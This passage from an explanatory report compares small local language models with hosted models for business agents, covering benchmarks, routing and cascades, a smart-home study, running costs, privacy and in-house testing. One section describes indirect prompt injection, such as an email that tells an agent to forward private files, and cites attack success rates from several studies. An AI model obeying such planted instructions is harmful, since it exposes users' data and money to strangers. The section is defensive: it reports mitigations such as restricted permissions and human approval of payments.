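| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 100.0 | 89.2 | 33.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 100.0 | 89.5 | 62.0 | 83.5 |

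Qwen3.5 9B trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on average, five times the headline gap. It is close on PinchBench, which has only 23 tasks, but 27 points behind on GAIA. GPT-5.4 scored below the 9B model on GAIA. That result is unlikely to reflect GPT-5.4's ability, and the set-up probably didn't suit it.

Replacing the model in an existing assistant with a smaller one can sharply lower its performance. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5 9B in OpenClaw, a popular assistant program, the PinchBench score fell from 96% to 62% and the GAIA score from 58% to 19%. OpenClaw's prompts and tool descriptions had been written for hosted models. When they ran the same unmodified 9B model in OpenJarvis, with settings adapted to it, the scores rose to 88% and 42%. About three quarters of the loss on PinchBench therefore came from the surrounding software. On GAIA, about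 40% of the loss remained.

They also had a hosted model study the local model's failures and propose changes to its prompts, tools, settings and sometimes its parameters. The program kept only changes that improved results on examples set aside for checking. With these changes, Qwen3.5 9B scored 100% on PinchBench. A typical search for changes cost about $16 in fees per benchmark. The checking examples came partly from standard benchmarks, so the improvement on someone's own email might be smaller. The method also sends records of the assistant's work, with personal details removed, to the hosted provider, and some people run a local model to avoid sending data to a provider.

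### Working in business software

Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested models on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow's product for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for accounts and stock. Each model could choose from a fixed list of tools, click through the web pages in a browser, or type terminal commands that sent requests directly to the system.

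They tested no model under 20 billion parameters. The two smallest had 27 and 31 billion. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Fixed tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 31.9 | 34.8 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 23.4 | 25.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | undisclosed | 37.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 |

The open models did best in the terminal, but still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23 and 31 points. In the browser, the gaps were 34 and 44 points. With a fixed list of tools, the gaps were 5 and 14 points, mainly because the list limited what Gemini could do. On ServiceNow, the list had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 tasks.

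A terminal isn't essential. When Bechard and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a single flexible tool that could send any request to the system, it completed 73.5% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% with the terminal and 32.9% with the fixed list. They didn't test the flexible tool with the open models. Small models have more trouble working out what to put in a flexible request, so a short list of tools that covers the whole job may suit them better.

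### Customer service

A widely used test, τ-bench, has one language model play a customer while the model being tested looks up records, follows company policy and makes changes. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that the test's usual scoring inflates some small models' results because it treats an empty reply or a badly formatted tool call as a technical fault. The software retries up to three times and, if the problem continues, leaves the attempt out of the score. Qwen3.5 4B ended half of its 150 attempts at airline tasks with an empty reply, yet it scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures, its score fell to 28.7%.

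They also made a Japanese version of the test and fixed some tasks that nobody could have solved reliably. The table shows results for the retail tasks as percentages.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | English, usual scoring | English, corrected scoring | Japanese, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 85.3 | 50.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 8 | – | – | 39.2 |
| LLM-jp-4.1 8B (built for Japanese) | 8 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
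| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 86.7 | 72.2 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | – | – | 34.5 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 75.1 |
| **Hosted** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 84.5 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | – | – | 84.5 |

Under the usual scoring, both small Qwen models appear to beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model from 2026. After the correction, the 9B model trails it by 9 points on retail tasks, 13 on airline tasks and 5 on phone support. The OpenJarvis study's customer-service scores come from a version of the same benchmark, so the 77.1% for Qwen3.5 9B may also be too high.

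In Japanese, the 9B model fell 35 to 47 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4B model sometimes switched to another language halfway through a conversation. LLM-jp's 8B model did much better, so a business that serves customers in Japanese should look at a model's training as well as its size.

Newer tasks are also harder. *Exstill* reports that most of the small open models that did well on the benchmark's second version scored only half as much on the third version's revised airline and retail tasks. Each set had only 20 tasks, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

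### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that completes a task once may fail when it tries the same task again. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) measured this by running three open-weight models five times on each of 40 tasks from construction companies' finance departments, such as coding invoices and checking payroll reports. All three models have at least 72 billion parameters, so this is evidence about agents in general and not about small models.

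DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate on a single attempt, 67%, but it completed only 38% of the tasks on all five attempts. Qwen2.5 72B had a single-attempt rate of 54% and completed 40% of the tasks on all five. With only 40 tasks, its slight lead on the stricter measure could easily be chance.

If DeepSeek had had the same 67% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed only 14% of the tasks five times in a row (0.67^5). The actual figure is much higher because some tasks were easy for it and others were not. All three models checked the payroll reports correctly every time. None reliably managed the tasks that would take a person under five minutes, such as deciding whether to hold a payment because of a supplier's insurance papers. The average is therefore a poor guide to which jobs a model can safely repeat.

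Srivastava had set the models to choose the most likely token every time, which should give the same answer to the same input. The variation came from the shared servers, where small rounding differences can change one token and then the rest of the answer. A model on a private machine may vary less when the input is identical, but customers word the same request in different ways.

*T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small models acting as agents that answered simulated customers who wanted to book flights, hotels, restaurants and other services. The table shows, in per cent, how often each model succeeded at least once in three attempts and how often it succeeded in all three.

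| Model | Total parameters (billions) | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 5 | 56.0 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 8 | 54.7 | 35.6 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 21 | 36.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 61.3 | 41.1 |
| **Hosted** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 50.7 | 34.5 |

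E4B is clearly more dependable than E2B, although E2B looks better in the first column. The comparison with the hosted models is less convincing. Gemma 4 26B played the customers, which may have made the conversations easier for other Gemma models. Attempts also failed if they didn't reproduce the reference tool calls and their results, even if they solved the problem in another valid way. In Yano and colleagues' test, the small Gemma models were far behind the hosted ones.

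The second column matters more to the shop if nobody checks the agent's work. If an employee reviews each booking and can ask for another attempt, the first column is closer to the results the shop would get.

### Instructions planted in documents

An agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions that strangers have put in them. For example, someone could write an email instructing the model to forward private files, and the model may do it as if the user had asked. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

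How often models follow planted instructions varies greatly with the kind of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in technical documents. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters followed them 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. The small models were much older than Claude Sonnet 5, so their size may not explain the difference.

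Size made no clear difference in a test that focused more on open-weight models. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), which used notices to pilots, found that attacks succeeded 53% to 64% of the time across seven such models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) similarly found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. It reports on a public competition with hosted and open agents, in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models.

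*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models with instructions that people had actually placed on web pages. Small models followed them 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium and closed models 0.6%. Small models warned about the instructions in only 5% of cases, compared with 25% for closed models. Small models often failed to produce any usable answer when pages were long, and they might have followed the instructions more often if they had handled those pages better.

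Even the lowest of these rates is too high for an agent that can pay people and reads hundreds of emails a day. Bechard and colleagues argue that the most useful protection is to limit what the agent's account can do, since a list of banned commands is easy to get around. In CFAgentBench, an agent has to prepare a payment and leave it for a person to approve. It fails if it sends the money itself, even if the amount and recipient are right. The shop could let its agent read orders and draft refunds, and have a member of staff release the payments.

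## Dividing work between a local and a hosted model

The shop could use a small local model to sort the emails and look up orders, and a hosted model to handle the refund disputes that take ten steps. It would then need a way to decide which model gets each task.

### Fixed assignments, routers and cascades

A fixed assignment sends every call of a given kind, such as sorting an email or planning a refund, to the same model. The kind of call is known in advance, so the choice is a line in a settings file and needs no extra computing. Someone has to test the models on each kind of call first, and test again when a prompt or a model changes. Its weakness is that it ignores differences between individual cases. If the small model sorts email, it also has to sort the unusual ones, such as a complaint about two orders written in three languages.

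A router selects a model for each request before any model answers it. The router can be a simple rule, such as sending anything over two pages to the hosted model, or a small model trained on past requests and a record of which model did well on each. A router can adapt to hard cases, but difficulty has to be estimated from the request alone, and even a short question like "Can we refuse this refund?" may depend on consumer law. Some routing mistakes only waste money, as in the simulation described earlier, but others give the user a bad answer.

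A cascade tries the small model first, checks its answer, and sends the request to the larger model only if the answer fails the check. The average cost of a request is

cost = s + e × h

where s is the cost of the small model and the check, h is the cost of the hosted model, and e is the share of requests that go on to it. If s is 0.1 cents, h is 1 cent and e is 30%, the average is 0.4 cents. If e is 95%, it is 1.05 cents, which is more than using the hosted model alone. On hard requests, the user also has to wait for both models.

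*Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) reports that a test run cost $0.93 with GPT-4o alone, $0.65 when an 8B model received the work first, and $0.36 when a 70B model did. The 8B model is much cheaper to run than the 70B model, so it must have passed far more of the work on to GPT-4o.

A cascade keeps a wrong answer from the smaller model if its check misses the error. SynConfRoute, the code-completion method described earlier, still kept some wrong completions even though it could check their syntax, which isn't possible with an email. The user can also decide when to use the larger model. *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post about local models, describes an assistant from the company Perplexity that starts every task on the user's own machine and asks permission before sending a step to a hosted model.

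### Five kinds of call in a smart home

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, from October 2026, tested fixed assignments in a working home-automation program. The program calls a language model for five purposes:

- sorting a request into one of four types, such as an immediate command or a standing rule
- choosing an action, such as listing devices or creating an automation
- turning a command into instructions for particular devices
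- planning a rule that runs continuously, such as switching on a light when a door opens
- writing the Python code that such a rule needs

The researchers wrote 280 test cases, using the real device lists of a household and an office, and ran each case once on nine models. The local models ran at 4 bits on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right, with the number of cases in brackets.

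| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Sorting (36) | Choosing action (28) | Device commands (116) | Planning (50) | Code (50) | All (280) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 50 | 71 | 34 | 8 | 24 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 5 | 83 | 89 | 56 | 46 | 34 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 8 | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 | 78.6 |
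| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 88.2 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 | 90.7 |
| **Hosted** | | | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | undisclosed | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 95.4 |

Gemma 4 12B came within two points of Claude Haiku 4.5 overall but was seven points behind Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking also depends on the kind of call. Qwen3.5 4B is as good as the 26B model at sorting requests but less than half as good at writing code.

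The researchers compared Gemma 4 26B with each hosted model case by case, and only code showed a clear difference. Sonnet 5 got ten code cases right that Gemma got wrong, with none the other way round (p = 0.002). Haiku 4.5 got eight right that Gemma got wrong, with one the other way round (p = 0.039). On device commands, Sonnet 5 was right in all five cases where the two models differed, as in the shop's test of 100 emails, so the test may have been too small to detect a real gap.

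This comparison wasn't run for the 12B model. Sonnet 5 got every code case right and the 12B model failed eight, so all eight disagreements favoured Sonnet, which gives p = 0.008. These cases required code that followed the program's own unusual rules. Gemma 4 26B matched the hosted models where ordinary Python was enough.

### Commands for devices that don't exist

In 39 of the 116 device commands, the user asked for a device that the building didn't have, so the right response was to do nothing. The next table shows these cases separately from the 77 that required an action. All figures are percentages, and some are calculated from the published totals.

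| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Right command, device present | Acted anyway, device absent | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 77 | 67 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 26 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 5 | 78 | 87.2 | 56 |

Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B have similar overall scores but fail in opposite ways. Gemma 4 E2B issued a command for 87.2% of the absent devices. Qwen3.5 4B never did, but it ignored 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list every time, so its 34% score doesn't show that it understood anything. A wrong command could be more dangerous than an ignored request, for example if it unlocks the wrong door.

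Constrained decoding would not have fixed this. Of the 70 commands that models issued in response to requests for absent devices, 53 named another device that was in the building, so a rule allowing only real devices would have let them through. Similarly, a shop's agent could refund the wrong order when it can't find the right one.

### What the split saved

The researchers then calculated how different assignments would have scored on the same cases and what the hosted calls would have cost. The row for models under 20 billion parameters is calculated from their results.

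| Assignment | Right (%) | Hosted fees for 280 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | $12.13 |
| Planning and code on Sonnet 5, the rest local | 93.9 | $2.15 |
| Planning and code on Claude Haiku 4.5, the rest local | 92.5 | $0.56 |
| Everything local, best model for each kind of call | 91.8 | $0 |
| Everything local, only models under 20 billion parameters | 89.6 | $0 |
| Everything on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.6 | $3.06 |

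The local models in both mixed arrangements have 12 billion parameters or fewer. These scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best model for each kind of call using the same cases they used to calculate the scores.

Most of the saving comes from device commands, which accounted for 81% of the Sonnet 5 bill. They were expensive because their prompts, which included the building's whole device list, averaged about 28,000 tokens. A 12B model handled these commands well.

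However, the small model, Gemma 4 12B, took 14 seconds on average to process a device command, compared with 3.2 seconds for Sonnet 5. Few people would wait that long for a light to come on. Giving the model a list of only the devices in the room the user mentions would probably reduce the delay more than a faster computer would.

The researchers also tried three arrangements in a real building, where one person judged whether each request had the right effect. Hosting only planning and code succeeded in 39 of 43 cases, the same as hosting everything, while running everything locally succeeded in 35. These counts leave out three cases affected by faults in the surrounding software. Hosted fees for all 46 cases were $0.70 when only planning and code were hosted, 28% of the $2.47 for hosting everything. The local model for device commands appears to have been Gemma 4 26B, so this isn't a test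 of a model under 20 billion parameters.

One arrangement could still be better than the other despite the tie. The fully hosted system failed at least two requests that the split handled. It ignored an instruction to turn off the living-room lights in two minutes, and it switched on every light in the house instead of setting up a proper rule for a door without a sensor. Because the totals are equal, the split must also have failed at least two requests that the hosted system handled. With four disagreements in 43 cases, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +8 points. The judge also knew which arrangement was running.

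### The argument for small models in agents

The best-known case for dividing work this way is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user. As of 2025, they counted most models below 10 billion parameters as small.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. The agent repeatedly asks for the same few kinds of output in one fixed format, and a small model can learn that format through fine-tuning. Running a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than running a 70B to 175B model. The paper recommends using small models by default and calling a large one only for open conversation or general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic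 Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends much the same.

Belcak and colleagues also describe how to convert an existing agent. The developer records its calls to the large model, removes private information, and sorts the calls into recurring tasks. For each task, the developer chooses a small model and fine-tunes it, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, then repeats the process as the work changes. Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent does and didn't test a small model in any of them.

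One objection to using small models is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Belcak and colleagues reply that a small model can be fine-tuned or given more time to reason, and that agents break hard jobs into simple parts. The home-automation results support their reply for sorting and, with the 12B model, for device commands, but not for code, although nobody had fine-tuned those models. In the tests by Karmakar and Chatterjee described earlier, small models were reliable for one or two tool calls but not for long plans.

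Some failures that look like weak reasoning come from the software around the model. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) tested 39 open-weight models on a database program. They found five faults in the program's server, including a tool that required a field that a related tool prohibited. Fixing the faults raised six models' scores by 6 to 21 points out of 30, without any change to the models or prompts.

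A reader raised another objection in a letter that NVIDIA published with Belcak's reply. Some people expect large reasoning models to replace step-by-step agents altogether, which would leave fewer simple calls to give to small models. Belcak answered that small models can reason too. In a later talk, published as Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak advised keeping a strong general model for when an agent plans or decides.

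Belcak and colleagues take the objection about cost most seriously, calling it a valid view and leaving the question open. The objection is that a big provider can keep its machines busy with many customers' requests, while a company running its own small model pays for idle hardware and for people to maintain it.

### When a machine pays for itself

A $2,000 computer that lasts 36 months costs about $56 a month. To find the break-even point, divide the monthly cost of running a model locally by the hosted price per million tokens:

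break-even volume = monthly local cost ÷ hosted price

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists July 2026 prices ranging from $0.30 per million input tokens for MiniMax M3, a large open-weight model, to $5 for Claude Opus 4.8. For $56, a user could buy about 185 million input tokens at the lower price or 11 million at the higher one.

Electricity and maintenance add to the cost of the machine. If it runs around the clock and draws 60 watts on average, it uses about 44 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $5 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If someone earning $40 an hour spends two hours a month on updates and problems, that adds $80, more than the monthly cost of the machine itself. The table shows how many million input tokens a month the user would need to break even. Its $0.10 column uses the price that *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection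 for Cost-Efficient Inference* lists for renting an 8B model from a host.

| Local costs counted | Monthly cost | At $0.10 per million | At $0.30 per million | At $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | $56 | 556 | 185 | 11 |
| Machine and electricity | $61 | 608 | 203 | 12 |
| Machine, electricity and staff | $141 | 1,408 | 469 | 28 |

Suppose each of the shop's 1,000 daily emails takes 1,000 input tokens, including the instructions, and 20 output tokens. That comes to 30 million input tokens and 0.6 million of the more expensive output tokens a month. The monthly bill would be about $165 with Claude Opus 4.8, $10 with MiniMax M3 and $3 with a rented 8B model. The local machine, at $141 a month, is a little cheaper than Opus but much more expensive than the other two. If the shop already owns a suitable computer and nobody has to spend extra time on it, the local model costs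 only the electricity.

The rented 8B model is the fairest comparison because the shop gets the same quality of answer either way. Comparing a local 8B model with Claude Opus combines the savings from using a smaller model and from owning the machine, and the shop can get most of the smaller-model saving without buying a machine. Prices are also falling. A news report quoted on the *Small Is Beautiful* page says DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs as little as a fraction of a cent per million tokens.

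Published break-even times are often much shorter because they assume heavy use. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, found that a $2,000 graphics card running a 30B model (above the 20-billion-parameter line) would pay for itself in 2.5 months compared with using GPT-5. They assumed that the card generates text at full speed for 160 hours a month, producing about 114 million tokens, and they left out staff costs. They recommend such models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but at 10 million the same calculation gives a break-even time of about 29 months.

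Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured electricity use for models including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They calculated that at 30 million tokens a *day*, a $2,000 card would pay for itself in 292 days against OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5 nano and in 4 days against Claude Opus 4.5. At one million tokens a day, the shop's volume, it would take 24 years against GPT-5 nano. These figures exclude the cost of staff and the rest of the computer.

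Idle time matters even more for a company that rents a whole graphics card by the hour. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on a data-centre card costing $6.98 an hour. When the card was fully busy, a million output tokens cost $0.31. At one request a second, they cost $7.60, because the company pays for the hour whether or not the card is working. One request a second is 86,400 a day. The shop gets only 1,000 emails a day, so the card, at $168 a day, would cost it 17 cents an email. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates that a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B costs about 65 times less per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that figure assumes a card busy with 64 requests at once.

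Programmers are the users most likely to break even. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-turn chat. But small models do much worse than hosted ones at this work, and hosted providers charge much less for repeated text. In the study by Peng, Lin and Lee, such discounts cut the price one developer paid for Claude Opus by 89%, to $0.57 per million tokens, compared with $2.83 on the company's own hardware.

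The company ran a 753B model on its own hardware, so the result isn't about small models, but it does show that token prices don't account for repair work. About 75% of the developer's code changes were repairs in the month with the local model, compared with 46% in the month with Claude. The agent software also changed, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

Discounts for repeated text would also reduce the savings in the home-automation study. The device list is the same each time, so if the program put it at the start of the prompt, a 90% discount on that text could cut the fully hosted bill from $12.13 to about $3. Splitting the work would still be cheaper, at $2.15.

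### Privacy, outages and versions

Some organisations choose between a local and a hosted model on privacy rather than cost. The reader who wrote to Belcak noted that many financial institutions can't send personal data or bank secrets to an outside AI service. With a local model, the text of a contract or a patient's letter can stay on a machine the organisation controls. Renting the same small model from a host doesn't give this protection, because the text is still sent outside the organisation.

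A system that runs its model locally can still expose private data. A web search sends out the search terms, and an agent connected to an online calendar sends data to the calendar's provider. The program may keep old conversations on the disk, where a thief or a curious colleague could read them. A cascade also sends the hardest requests to the hosted model, and these may be the most sensitive ones, such as a complicated complaint about an injury. The shop could add a rule that certain kinds of request never leave the machine, even if the small model's answer is poor.

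Once downloaded, a local model works without an internet connection, such as on a train or during an outage, as long as the job doesn't need online tools. It also keeps working when hosted services fail. *Small Is Beautiful* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had faults within a few hours of one another one morning in early September 2026, and that Google's Gemini probably did too. But a shop with only one computer loses its local model if that computer breaks, so it could use the local and hosted models as backups for each other.

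A downloaded model stays the same until the user replaces it, while a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. This matters when someone has carefully tested a model on a particular job. Updating the program that runs a local model can still change its answers, such as by altering the prompt format, so it is safer to keep the program's old version until the new one has passed the same tests. The user also has to find and install improvements that a hosted provider would supply automatically.

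### Testing a model on one's own work

Published scores can help someone choose two or three models to try. A test on the user's own work takes perhaps a day or two:

1. Collect at least 100 real cases from past work, in roughly the proportions in which they normally arrive. Include some where the right response is to do nothing or ask a question.
2. Write down what counts as a pass, and choose the pass mark before seeing any results. The standard might be that a colleague could send the reply without changing it.
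3. List the grave errors separately, such as paying the wrong person or missing a safety complaint.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings on a different set of cases, since tuning them on the test cases would make the scores too high.
5. Run the local and hosted models on the same cases. If the cases are confidential, replace the names and other private details before sending them to the hosted model.
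6. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers, and have someone who knows the work mark them. A second person should mark a sample, because two people may disagree about what is good enough.
7. Count the passes and the grave errors, and record how long each answer took and how long it took to correct.

The pass rate from 100 cases is only approximate. If a model passes 90, the 95% margin of error is

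1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.059

or about 6 points either way. A model that scores 90% may really be a little below a pass mark of 88%. With 400 cases, the margin falls to about 3 points.

Finding no grave errors in 100 cases also doesn't show that the true rate is close to zero, as with the charger reports described earlier. As a rough rule, after n cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. Here that is about 3%, which for the shop would mean up to 30 grave errors a day. If even a few such errors would be unacceptable, a person or an ordinary program should check those cases, whichever model handles them.

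If the small model passes, the shop can run it alongside the existing process for a couple of weeks before relying on it. In the home-automation study, some faults appeared only when the whole system was running, including a bug in the surrounding program that made correct code fail. The shop should also keep the test cases and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the software.
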